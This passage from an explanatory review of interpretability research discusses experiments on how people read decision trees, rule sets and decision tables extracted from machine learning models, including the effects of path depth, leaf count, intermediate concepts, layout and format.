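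The choice of animals may also have made the classify task too easy. Someone who sees that an animal has feathers can answer "bird" without looking at the tree. Background knowledge would lead to wrong answers where an extracted model disagrees with what the reader already believes, which is often where the model is most interesting.

### How far down the reader has to go

Piltaver and colleagues' main finding concerns question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer a question. For a classify question, this is the number of conditions on the path the case follows, so classifying a patient with a positive blood test has a question depth of 1 in tree A.

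To separate the effect of question depth from that of tree size, the researchers compared questions about trees with the same number of leaves and the same branching. They made 18 such comparisons on the classify task, each between one question depth and the next. Respondents took significantly longer to answer the deeper question in 13 comparisons and rated it significantly more difficult in 16.

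Unsurprisingly, three checks took longer than two, but the number of leaves mattered less than the number of checks. Extra leaves slowed people down on the classify and explain tasks only when the question was not trivial, because a reader can ignore the rest of the tree when the answer lies just below the top. The difference between the effects of checks and leaves was smaller for validate and discover questions, which require people to look through more of the tree.

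Average path length is therefore the average question depth of the classify questions readers will face. These results are a good reason to prefer average path length to leaf count when people will use a tree to classify individual cases, but it is a weaker guide when they want to study the whole model.

Deeper questions produced more mistakes in every task except classify, but neither question depth nor any property of the trees had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This is partly because there were few mistakes to analyse. Respondents gave only about 50 wrong answers to the 30 classify questions, or fewer than two per question.

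The small number of respondents was also a limitation. A paired comparison of accuracy depends only on the people who get one question right and the other wrong. Suppose five of the 52 respondents had failed only the deeper question and nobody had failed only the shallower one. Accuracy would have fallen by almost ten percentage points, but the exact version of the test would have given a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Piltaver and colleagues also had to correct for making many comparisons, which made significance even harder to reach. Structure may therefore still affect accuracy on these small trees, but any effect was too small or too rare for the study to detect.

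A much larger experiment did find a fall in accuracy. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The inputs were artificial numbers with names like "a" and "b", so participants could not rely on background knowledge.

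For each model, participants first worked out the output for one case. They then said what the output would be if one input changed slightly. There were two possible answers, and the researchers chose the cases so that guessing and repeating the first answer would each be right half the time.

| Model | First question correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
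| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Trees did best, but 77% is poor compared with the 97.6% in the animal survey, especially since guessing would give 50%. If everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, only about 54% of participants worked out the first answer. Plausible reasons for the difference are that the participants were members of the public with at least a high school education, the conditions compared meaningless numbers (many of them negative), and some of the paths were long.

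Slack and colleagues wanted a single measure of effort that would work for every kind of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs to produce an output. In one of their example trees, a case that ended at depth 5 needed 17 operations and a case that ended at depth 10 needed 32. At each internal node the program looks up an input, checks whether it has reached a leaf and compares the input with a boundary. That makes three operations per level, plus two at the leaf:

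operations = 3 × depth of the leaf + 2

For a decision tree, then, the operation count measures the same thing as question depth, in different units. Slack and colleagues found that people took longer as the count rose, as in the animal survey, and that for trees they also became less accurate. Their trees had no depth limit, and the path of depth 10 in their example is longer than any in the animal survey. Perhaps a few extra conditions only slow people down, and mistakes become common once the path is long enough. This would explain both studies' results, but the studies differed in too many other ways for us to be confident of it.

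The evidence on accuracy also has weaknesses. Each person saw only one tree, so comparing short and long paths largely means comparing different people looking at different trees. Slack and colleagues judged the trend from graphs and reported no significance test for it.

The networks and regressions showed no clear link between operations and accuracy. Each network or regression needed the same number of operations for every case, and the networks' counts didn't overlap with the regressions', so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the type of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one. A tree would need a path of about 33 conditions to reach that count. There is little reason to draw such a tree, but without one we can't tell from this experiment whether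 people failed because of the amount of arithmetic or because of something else about networks.

### Rating a whole tree

After the graded tasks in the animal survey, respondents rated how easy each of 11 trees was to comprehend, from "very easy" to "very difficult". Piltaver and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the average ratings and each of several structural measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose in a perfectly straight line with the measure, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for each correlation, given that there are only 11 trees.

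| Measure | Correlation with average difficulty | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Branching sum, weighted by share of cases | 0.94 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Branching sum, unweighted | 0.90 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| Depth sum, unweighted | 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| Depth | 0.57 | −0.05 to 0.87 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 | −0.48 to 0.70 |

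Leaf count ranks first here, which is compatible with the finding about question depth because the respondents were doing a different task. Someone rating a whole tree has no particular case in mind, so they naturally judge how much there is to take in, and each leaf adds a path to read and an outcome to remember. Someone answering a question about a single animal follows one path and can ignore the rest. Adding ten leaves under the "no" branch at the top of tree A would make the tree look much harder, but it would take no longer to classify a patient with a positive test.

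Both results can therefore be right, and which one matters depends on how people will use the tree. The number of leaves matters to a hospital that wants to audit a whole model before adopting it, while the length of the paths that most patients take matters to a nurse who looks up one patient at a time.

The correlation of 0.97 calls for some caution. It comes from 11 small trees about animals, none of which had an average rating as hard as "difficult to comprehend". It also describes average ratings, which are less noisy than any one person's ratings. Most individual ratings were within one point of the average, but on a five-point scale that still allows a lot of disagreement. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to large trees.

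The ranking of the measures is even less certain. In trees with two branches at every internal node, leaf count and node count always give the same ranking, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.88 must come from the few trees with wider branching. A tree with nine leaves has 17 nodes if every internal node has two branches, but only 13 if every one has three. The second tree is simpler by node count, but respondents as a group didn't find it simpler.

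When the survey showed a deeper tree with two branches per node beside a shallower one with three, 42% of respondents saw little or no difference. The others had strong opinions, but half preferred the deeper tree and half the shallower one. The correlation for branching factor may therefore be low because opposite preferences cancel out in the average. Respondents were similarly split about depth when the number of leaves stayed the same.

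*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) found no such link between size and ratings among lay readers. The study turned trees that predict heart disease into written explanations and analysed responses from 49 people recruited online. Some explanations described only the path that applied to one patient. Others listed every rule that led to a prediction of high risk and identified the one that applied. The easier explanations came from trees with 6 leaves, and the harder ones from trees with 9 or 10.

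After reading each explanation, participants chose the patient characteristics they thought the model had used. The error score is the share of all characteristics that they wrongly chose or wrongly left out. Participants also rated how well they understood what the model would do for another patient, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Understanding rating | Error score |
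|---|---|---|---|
| One path, easier | 6 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| One path, harder | 9 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| All high-risk rules, easier | 6 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| All high-risk rules, harder | 10 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Errors rose significantly from the easier to the harder explanations, but ratings hardly changed. People who read the longest explanation made the most errors and gave the highest ratings. A researcher who collected only ratings in this experiment would have missed the increase in errors.

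Differences between the studies might explain why the ratings followed size in one and not in the other. The animal survey showed people complete drawings, in which the number of leaves is obvious, and asked them to rate the trees after a long session of using them. Sivaprasad and colleagues showed text, and readers of the one-path explanations never saw how big the tree was. Their rating question was also about predicting the model's behaviour, which is hard to judge without trying it.

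### Wording, names and drawing style

The harder heart disease explanations differed from the easier ones in wording as well as size. They used "even if" to introduce conditions that seemed to count against the prediction. In one example, a patient is at high risk because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks a lot, even if he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. When participants listed the characteristics the model had used, about half or more left out each one that came after "even if". Sivaprasad and colleagues counted these omissions as errors because the conditions were on the path.

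I think that verdict is too strict.

In that example, heavy smokers and people with high cholesterol are also at high risk, so neither condition affects the prediction for someone who drinks heavily and has an unhealthy weight. Both are redundant by Izza and colleagues' definition. A participant who left out smoking would have given a shorter and arguably better explanation but lost marks for it. Some of the rise in errors may therefore be due to the scoring, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of a larger tree.

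In the animal survey, respondents took longer to check negated statements than positive ones, found them more difficult and made more mistakes. Piltaver and colleagues report that this effect was larger than that of question depth, leaf count or branching, and conclude that models should avoid negated statements wherever possible. This is sensible advice, but the negations in the experiment were in the statements that people checked against the tree, so the experiment does not show that negated conditions inside a tree cause the same trouble.

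Survey respondents also saw pairs of trees side by side and judged which was more comprehensible. A score of 0 means no difference, and 3 means one tree is much more comprehensible.

| Preferred version | Other version | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured drawing | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Random names | 1.54 |
| Coloured drawing | Simpler drawing from another program | 1.1 |
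| Shallow branches on the left | Branches in random order | 0.56 |

Respondents minded random names in place of meaningful ones nearly as much as a tree with 10 leaves instead of 4. This supports Freitas's complaint that structural measures ignore content, since changing the names doesn't change a tree's counts.

Colour helped too, mainly through small pie charts at each node that showed how many animals of each class had reached it. A few respondents preferred the simpler drawing, perhaps because the extra information distracted them. Layout made less difference. Almost half of respondents saw no difference between the orderly and random layouts, 42% preferred the orderly one and fewer than 10% preferred the random one.

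These are only opinions, each based on a single pair of trees. Respondents had also seen the coloured style throughout the survey, so it was already familiar to them, as Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody timed or graded people on the different drawings. Even so, the preference for a drawing over plain text is strong enough that an experimenter comparing trees with another format should draw the trees carefully. Otherwise, a tree could do worse than a table just because it was badly drawn.

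### Putting the right conditions at the top

Piltaver and colleagues conclude from their results on question depth that a tree should deal with the most common and most important cases near the top and leave the rest for deeper leaves. *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) presents an algorithm with a similar goal, for medical and scientific data in which a positive result matters most. The algorithm shortened the explanations of positive predictions by over 40.8% compared with an ordinary tree-growing method. Those explanations should be quicker to follow if question depth affects readers as the animal survey suggests, but the figure measures the number of conditions, not readers' performance.

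The arrangement of the conditions may also affect how easily people remember a tree. A fast-and-frugal tree has at least one leaf directly below every condition, so the reader can often stop early. Tree A is fast-and-frugal, but Tree B isn't, because both answers to its first question lead to another question. Chng's *Comparing Human Use of Fast & Frugal Tree with Machine-Learning Tree* describes an experiment in which people learned either a fast-and-frugal tree or one grown by C4.5, then evaluated cars from memory. Preliminary results suggested that the fast-and-frugal tree was easier to use, even when both trees used the same number of inputs.

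People who succeeded with the C4.5 tree tended to drop some of its branches, which left them with something close to a fast-and-frugal tree. If people did the same with a tree extracted from a network, the simplified rules would be easy to remember, but their fidelity to the network might be lower than the figure reported for the full tree. An experimenter could check this by comparing people's answers with the network's outputs as well as with the tree's.

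### Predicting comprehension from a tree's properties

If leaf count suits some purposes and path length suits others, it might be better to learn the right measure from readers than to choose one in advance. Slack and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Lage and colleagues included user studies in model selection. The structural measure the process ended up optimising, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, differed between data sets, which is some evidence that the best measure varies.

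Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, trained a machine learning model to predict how well people would understand a tree. They wanted to teach people to classify cases themselves. A tree with more rules contains more knowledge, but too many rules can overwhelm the learner, so the problem is to find the best subset to teach.

The researchers began with a series of experiments in which people used decision trees to learn to spot patients who needed further tests for suspected cancer. How well people understood a tree correlated with its characteristics. The researchers used these results to build their predictor, which could help choose between candidate trees. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, they found significant improvements in both understanding and classification.

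The predictor's success on the second data set, which covers a different disease, suggests that some of the relationship between a tree's properties and people's understanding carries over, at least within medicine. A predictor that only fit peculiarities of the cancer trees would probably have been little use there. A program can't test thousands of candidate trees on people, so the researchers test a limited number and use the predictor to estimate how people would do with the others.

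A predictor of this kind still depends on the task and readers it was trained on, so different uses may well need different predictors. Cohen Arbiv and colleagues studied people who were learning to make the decisions themselves, for whom the total number of rules is likely to matter a great deal. Someone who consults a printed tree has less to remember, and the results on question depth suggest that path length would matter more.

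Research on new tree-growing methods still usually uses leaf count and depth as stand-ins for interpretability. *Literati* (2026) describes interpretability as highly sensitive to both, and presents an algorithm that achieves the same accuracy with fewer leaves by allowing more complicated conditions at each node. On one data set, its trees needed 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. The respondents in the animal survey saw short conditions, such as whether an animal has feathers, so we can't infer from their ratings whether a tree with 20 leaves and complicated conditions is easier to understand than one with 40 leaves and simple conditions.

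## Experiments on the length and structure of rule sets

A rule set has no depth, since readers can take its rules in any order, but it can be hard to use in other ways. It may have many lines or long ones, repeat the same conditions across rules, or define new terms that other lines rely on. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much each of these slows people down. Much the same team had already run a simpler version of the experiment, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). They chose rule sets partly because Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues had found that people described the behaviour of rule sets faster and more accurately than that of rule lists.

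### Rules about aliens

Participants read rules that a computer had supposedly learned about aliens. In one version the rules described what each alien liked to eat in various circumstances, and in the other they described which drugs would treat its symptoms. Every question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about food or medicine, or on the previous question. A list on the screen showed which foods or drugs belonged to each category, for example that bagels, rice and pasta are grains.

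The researchers wrote the rules by hand, which let them change one property at a time. They ran three experiments:

| Experiment | What varied | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines in the rule set | 2, 5 or 10 |
| | Terms in the output of each line | 2 or 5 |
| Intermediate concepts | Number of concepts | 1, 3 or 5 |
| | Presentation | Named or left implicit |
| Repetition | Times each relevant condition appeared | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |

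Each experiment had a recipe version and a medicine version with identical logic. Every participant did all three tasks. In the simulation task, participants chose a food or drug that would suit the alien. In the verification task, they saw a suggestion and said whether it would suit the alien. In the counterfactual task, they saw a suggestion and a change to one fact about the alien, such as a symptom, and said whether the change would affect the suggestion's suitability.

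Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They analysed the results of only 367, mostly because the rest had failed both sets of three practice questions. The results therefore apply to people who could already handle simple logic, and are weak evidence about the majority who couldn't or were rushing to get paid.

### Why a named concept should help

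An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules treat as a unit. Narayanan and colleagues used the example of "windy", which the rules defined as the alien checking the news or coughing. Here is a short rule set in the same style, with the concept named:

```
coughing or checking the news → windy
windy and weekend → fruit and grains
windy and laughing → spices or vegetables
```

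And here it is with the concept left implicit:

```
(coughing or checking the news) and weekend → fruit and grains
(coughing or checking the news) and laughing → spices or vegetables
```

Both versions recommend fruit and grains for an alien that is coughing at the weekend. Lage and colleagues expected the named version to be quicker to use. They based this on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 proposal that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can be a large "chunk". The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until you see them as CIA, FBI and NSA. Lage and colleagues therefore call their intermediate concepts cognitive chunks. If readers can treat "windy" as a single chunk, they can remember one thing instead of two.

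This matters for extracted models because many methods could produce such concepts. Narayanan and colleagues compare naming a concept to naming a unit inside a neural network. An extraction program that describes a network unit by unit would produce rules with many intermediate concepts, while one that uses only the network's inputs and outputs, like Trepan, doesn't need them.

### Response time

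Lage and colleagues timed only the correct answers and compared each person's times with that person's own average. They then estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added:

| Change | Medicine | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more output term per line | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of leaving them implicit | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
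| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

These figures imply that going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds. Going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds, and going from two output terms to five added 5 to 7. Going from two repetitions to five added 3 to 6 seconds, which was not statistically significant. Lage and colleagues therefore rank intermediate concepts first, size second and repeated terms last.

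The effects of concepts were significant in both domains, but those of size were significant in only one. The paper identifies that domain as recipes, but its p-values indicate medicine, so one of the two is presumably mislabelled. This matters little here because the estimates for the two domains are so similar.

The top of the ranking is somewhat uncertain. In the 2018 study, which used only the verification task, each extra line added 3.8 seconds for recipes and 3.3 for medicine. Going from two lines to ten would therefore add about 30 seconds for recipes and 26 for medicine. Going from one concept to five would add about 34 seconds for recipes but only 18 for medicine, so size mattered more in the medicine domain. In both studies, repetition mattered much less than the number of lines.

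Comparing a concept to a line is also a problem because a reader can skip a line that doesn't fit the alien, but participants had to use every concept to reach the answer. The researchers designed the questions this way to stop people from skimming, which is sensible, but rule sets with more concepts therefore also required more checks. The extra checks may explain the extra time, as they did in the animal survey. If so, a concept that a reader can ignore would add little more time than any other line.

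### Why naming the concepts slowed people down

Participants took longer when the concepts had names, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

The design also made named concepts unlikely to help. Naming a concept shortens a rule set only if the rules use it often enough. In the example above, both versions have six conditions on the left-hand side, and the named version has an extra line. Each named concept appeared just twice, according to the technical report on the experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants also met a new alien with new rules at every question, so they had no time to get used to a definition, as someone who used the same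 rules every day would.

Another reason is that "windy" is not really a chunk in Miller's sense. "CIA" is easy to remember because we already know what it is. People don't normally think of coughing and checking the news as a unit, so participants had to learn an arbitrary definition before they could use it. The rules also stayed on the screen, so participants had less need to save memory.

An experiment with family relationships was more likely to show a benefit from naming intermediate concepts. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues gave rules to 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in logic programming. Defining a great-grandparent using only "mother" and "father" takes eight rules with three conditions each, or 24 conditions in total, because each of the three links in the chain can be either. If we first define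 a parent as a mother or a father, three rules with five conditions in total are enough.

The students saw some definitions with this extra concept and some without it. The researchers labelled it "p1", so the students had to work out that it meant "parent". Schmid and colleagues report that comprehension was better when the extra concept made the rules more compact, and when readers could match an unfamiliar label to a relationship they already knew. In a pilot study, some students wrote the familiar names on their answer sheets unprompted.

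Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the hypothesis about compact rules as only partially confirmed, and note that encouraging students to think of meaningful names did not improve their comprehension. The two experiments are still compatible. A name probably helps when it replaces a lot of text and refers to something the reader recognises, and the alien rules met neither condition. Concepts extracted from a network may also fail the second condition, since units inside a network rarely represent anything with a name.

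### Accuracy and rated difficulty

No kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Someone with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly when there is one concept would have an estimated chance of about 94% when there are five. Leaving the concepts implicit may have lowered accuracy slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The type of task mattered much more. In the size experiment, someone with a 95% chance of answering a simulation question correctly would have had only about an 80% chance on the corresponding counterfactual question. Counterfactual questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer in that experiment, probably because people had to apply the rules twice.

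People needed about 24 seconds more to reach the same accuracy with a rule set containing five intermediate concepts than with one containing a single concept. A study that recorded only accuracy would have missed this difference. Participants had unlimited time and were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so they could deal with harder rules by slowing down. In pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers asked people to hurry or set a time limit. Equal accuracy without time pressure is therefore weak evidence of how the same rules would work in a busy clinic.

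The 2018 study found significant effects on accuracy in the medicine domain. Accuracy fell as the rule set got longer but rose with the number of concepts. Narayanan and colleagues speculate that some kinds of complexity make people concentrate harder. Neither effect reappeared in 2019, so the evidence for both is weak.

After each question, participants rated how difficult the rules were to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The ratings followed the response times closely. Five concepts instead of one raised the average rating by 0.7 points for medicine and 1.0 for recipes. Ten lines instead of two raised it by 0.4, and five output terms instead of two raised it by roughly the same amount. Extra repetitions raised it by 0.2 at most. Participants also found named concepts slightly harder than implicit ones.

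Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might save money by using only the simulation task and by collecting ratings instead of timing people. Using only simulation is reasonable for ranking kinds of complexity, since the effects on time were similar in all three tasks, but it would hide how badly people do on counterfactual questions. Replacing timing with ratings is riskier because Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so, as Lage and colleagues point out, they may simply have disliked whatever slowed them down. Ratings also don't always track performance, as Sivaprasad and colleagues' study of heart disease explanations showed.

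Programs that learn rules often minimise the overlap between them, which reduces repetition. Since repetition had so little effect, Lage and colleagues also suggest that people who write these programs might do better to focus on shortening the rule set and limiting new concepts. This is fair as far as reading time goes, but if two overlapping rules match the same patient and make different predictions, the reader still needs some way to choose between them.

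### What the aliens leave out

The invented setting avoids a weakness of the animal survey, where people could answer some questions from background knowledge. People have no background knowledge about what an alien likes to eat on a windy weekend, so they can only answer correctly by using the rules or by luck.

But people who read an extracted model usually know something about the subject, and that knowledge can help or hinder them. A doctor can recognize which conditions belong together, but she can also be tempted to skip a rule that looks wrong. The alien experiments can't detect either effect, or show whether people find a longer rule more believable than a shorter one.

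The researchers describe recipes as a low-risk domain and medicine as a high-risk one, because a mistake about drugs could be fatal. But the patients were imaginary aliens, and participants lost nothing by being wrong. The similar results in the two domains show that the vocabulary made little difference when the logic was the same, but not that people read rules the same way when a real patient's health depends on them.

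Each question was also about a single alien, whereas an audit would require questions about the rule set as a whole. The longest rule sets had ten lines, not counting any definitions, so the estimate of about a second per line may not hold for a model with 50 lines.

### Lining up the conditions

The way rules are presented can also affect how easy they are to read. In pilot studies for the alien experiments, the researchers tried writing the rules as paragraphs, putting the outcome before the conditions and changing the text colours. All of these affected time and accuracy. They then used one fixed layout, with separate lines, conditions in blue and outcomes in orange.

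Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, did the reverse, keeping the rules fixed and changing the layout. Rules in ordinary text look something like this:

- If calcium is high and zinc is low, risk is high.
- If magnesium is low and calcium is high, risk is high.
- If zinc is high and magnesium is high, risk is low.

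The same rules can be lined up so that each input has its own column:

| Calcium | Magnesium | Zinc | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | – | low | high |
| high | low | – | high |
| – | high | high | low |

To find the rules about calcium in the first version, you have to read every line. In the second, you look down one column.

The main test used 18 rules that a program had learned from data on diabetes. The rules covered eight inputs, with up to three conditions per rule. In a pilot study, people could guess the answers from what they knew about age and weight, so the researchers renamed the inputs after minerals. They recruited 338 people online and divided them into four groups. One group saw ordinary text, and the other three saw aligned columns containing text, coloured symbols or both.

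There were two kinds of question. The first gave conditions and asked about predictions, such as which prediction is most common among the rules that fit a person with high calcium. The second gave a prediction and asked about conditions, such as which magnesium value is most common among the rules that predict high risk. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021), the longer version of the paper, explains that people often have only a partly described case in mind, like a doctor thinking of a typical patient.

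| Layout | Time saved on the first kind of question | Time saved on the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned text | 18.4 s | 7.4 s |
| Aligned symbols | 19.4 s | 11.5 s |
| Aligned text and symbols | 18.6 s | 9.9 s |

People who read ordinary text took about 40 seconds per question, so alignment nearly halved the time for the first kind of question. Symbols added little except on the second kind. Accuracy was high in every group and within three percentage points of the ordinary text group's, so a study that recorded only accuracy would again have missed nearly all the differences between the groups.

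These effects are large for a change that leaves the number of rules, conditions and inputs the same, and no structural measure could have predicted them. They are probably close to the largest that alignment can produce, because both kinds of question required people to compare many rules. Alignment might help less when someone wants the prediction for one fully described patient. Aligned rules also take up more space, which becomes a problem when there are many inputs and each rule uses only a few.

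An aligned rule set looks very much like a decision table turned on its side. If people do better with a table than with written rules, the columns may be much of the reason, and an experiment that compares the two formats should account for this.

### Readers who edit the rules

In all of these experiments, people read rules that they could not change. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a model better if they can rewrite it. The system extracts a decision tree from a neural network and displays it as a flowchart. It can also build a network from a tree that the user has written. Chen and colleagues expected rewriting to help because of the generation effect, the finding that people learn material better when they produce it themselves.

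The 43 participants were students from many disciplines. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain, a program that suggested improvements. They predicted the model's output for 20 cases in each of three subjects, first without seeing the tree and then with it. The model had two possible outputs, so guessing would get half right.

| Subject | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
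|---|---|---|---|
| Income, without tree | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income, with tree | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices, without tree | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices, with tree | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease, without tree | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease, with tree | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The editors did much better than the readers and also felt they understood more. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated their understanding of the model's rules at about 1.8, compared with 0.6 for the readers.

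The comparison doesn't show that editing improves understanding, because the groups were predicting different models. The editors predicted a model based on rules they had written or changed, while the readers predicted one that the researchers had deliberately trained on different data so that it would conflict with guidelines all participants had seen beforehand. One editor said she knew the rule well because she had created it, but this doesn't show whether she would understand somebody else's model any better. A fairer test would give each editor's finished tree to another person who could only read it, then compare their scores.

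Chen and colleagues also say that the editors gained more than the readers from seeing the tree, but their figures support this only for house prices. For heart disease, the readers improved by 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for the editors who used CoExplain and 4 for those who worked by hand, although the editors had less room to improve.

The most surprising number in the table is the readers' 61.9% for house prices. They had the tree in front of them, it was at most four levels deep, and the trees for that subject matched their networks in about 97% of cases. People in the animal survey rarely misclassified a case with trees of a similar size. One reader complained that more bedrooms led to a lower price when logically it should be higher. Perhaps some readers saw what the tree predicted but answered according to their own beliefs, which an experiment about aliens could not reveal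 because readers have no prior beliefs about them.

Editing a network changes it, so it doesn't suit someone who wants to understand what the original network does. That person could perhaps get some of the benefit of writing rules by trying to predict the tree before looking at it. Editing also reduced accuracy on data like those used for training, from 78.9% for networks that participants could only read about to 59.8% for networks edited by hand and 69.9% for those edited with CoExplain. This loss may be acceptable to someone who wants a model that follows their own reasoning.

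## Experiments comparing tables, trees, rules and text

The experiments so far mostly compared trees with other trees, or rule sets with other rule sets. Someone who has extracted a model from a network also has to decide which format to show people. Researchers were already comparing formats in the mid-1980s, because programmers and business analysts needed a good way to write down the logic of a program. Researchers still disagree about which format people understand best.

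### Tables ahead of trees

The broadest comparison comes from Johan Huysmans, Karel Dejaeger and colleagues. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule* (2011), they tested 51 novices on credit decisions. They used single-hit decision tables, trees with two branches at every internal node, propositional rules and oblique rules. Propositional rules are ordinary if-then rules, in which each condition tests one input. A condition in an oblique rule combines several inputs, as in the second of these invented examples:

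- Propositional: if monthly income is over 3,000 and debt is under 10,000, accept the loan.
- Oblique: if 5 × monthly income − debt is over 8,000, accept the loan.

Anyone can check the first rule, which is propositional, by looking at two numbers. The second rule, which is oblique, takes some arithmetic. Under it, an applicant who earns 2,000 a month gets the loan only if they owe less than 2,000, but one who earns 4,000 gets it if they owe less than 12,000. Counting conditions still makes the oblique rule look simpler, because it has one condition and the propositional rule has two.

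The participants did three tasks, including classifying an applicant and answering questions about the model's logic. Huysmans and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right, how long it took and how confident the participant was. Participants did significantly better with tables on all three measures. In a vote after the test, they also clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

Piltaver and colleagues reviewed this experiment while designing the animal survey. They report that questions about a model's logic, such as whether a statement about it was true, were considerably harder than classifying a new case, and that participants could clearly tell how difficult the questions were. The confidence scores are therefore more informative than if participants had felt equally sure of every answer.

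Later accounts of this study conflict about the effect of model size. According to Piltaver and colleagues, people who used larger models were slower, less accurate and less confident. Freitas, in his 2014 position paper, says that comprehensibility tended to rise with size. The two accounts may be about different comparisons. A table can easily have more parts than an equivalent rule set. For example, Mues and colleagues wrote the same loan model as either 14 columns or five rules. If people did best with the format that had the most parts, comprehension would rise with size across formats, even if it fell with size within each format. This explanation is only a guess. The account of Piltaver and colleagues fits better with the experiments on aliens and heart disease, but it would be unwise to base any claim about size on this study.

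The experimenters' background also matters. Jan Vanthienen, one of the experiment's five authors, had spent much of his career on decision tables. *An Overview of Decision Table Literature 1982-1995* (Verhelle and Vanthienen, 1996) lists 217 publications. Vanthienen wrote or co-wrote at least ten of them, including three about Prologa, a program for building tables. Mues, another author, had also worked on tables for credit scoring. Any format can be drawn well or badly, and people who have worked on tables for years presumably know how to draw a good one, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

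### Trees ahead of tables

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Systems analysts use tables and trees to show programmers what a computer system should do and to check the logic with its future users. *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues, 1992) tested how well each format worked for users when checking logic and solving problems. Participants used the tables or trees to make decisions in a computer investment game. Freitas describes an investment-game study with 67 participants, evidently this one, in which trees did better than tables.

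Subramanian and colleagues chose a game to get motivated and engaged participants, which is a strength of the design. Unlike participants in the alien experiments, a player who misreads a tree makes a bad investment as a result. But success in a game can depend on more than reading, such as how much risk a player likes to take.

Vanthienen replied in 1994 with *A More General Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree*, arguing that the experiments might have important shortcomings. In 2011 he co-authored the study that favoured tables. He may have been right about the shortcomings, but the 2011 result would be easier to accept if someone with no stake in either format had repeated it.

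Tables also did badly in a laboratory experiment with programmers. Vessey and Weber (1986), in *Structured Tools and Conditional Logic*, divided the work of turning a description into code into two tasks. "Taxonomizing" is identifying the conditions that lead to each action, and "sequencing" is putting the results into a linear order that a computer can run. Only taxonomizing is much like reading an extracted model. People taxonomized best with trees, less well with structured English (ordinary words in a strict if-then layout) and worst with tables.

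So trees did better than tables in 1986 and 1992, and tables did better than trees in 2011. In *RuleMatrix*, Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) conclude that there is no consensus on trees being the best way to show this kind of model. Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson add to the disagreement with a study in which people judged trees more understandable than rules, although it collected opinions about models and did not include tables.

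### Matching the format to the task

One possible reason for the disagreement is that the experiments set different tasks. According to the idea of cognitive fit, which researchers developed partly through work on programmers, a format helps when it matches the way a person goes about the task at hand. The running example shows how this could work:

| Question | Tree A | Table | Rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
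| What does the model predict for a 70-year-old non-smoker with a negative test? | Follow three branches to a leaf | Rule out columns, one row at a time, until one is left | Reject both rules and use the default |
| Which patients get a prediction of disease? | Find both disease leaves and trace each path back to the top | Find "disease" twice in the bottom row and read up the columns | Read the two rules |
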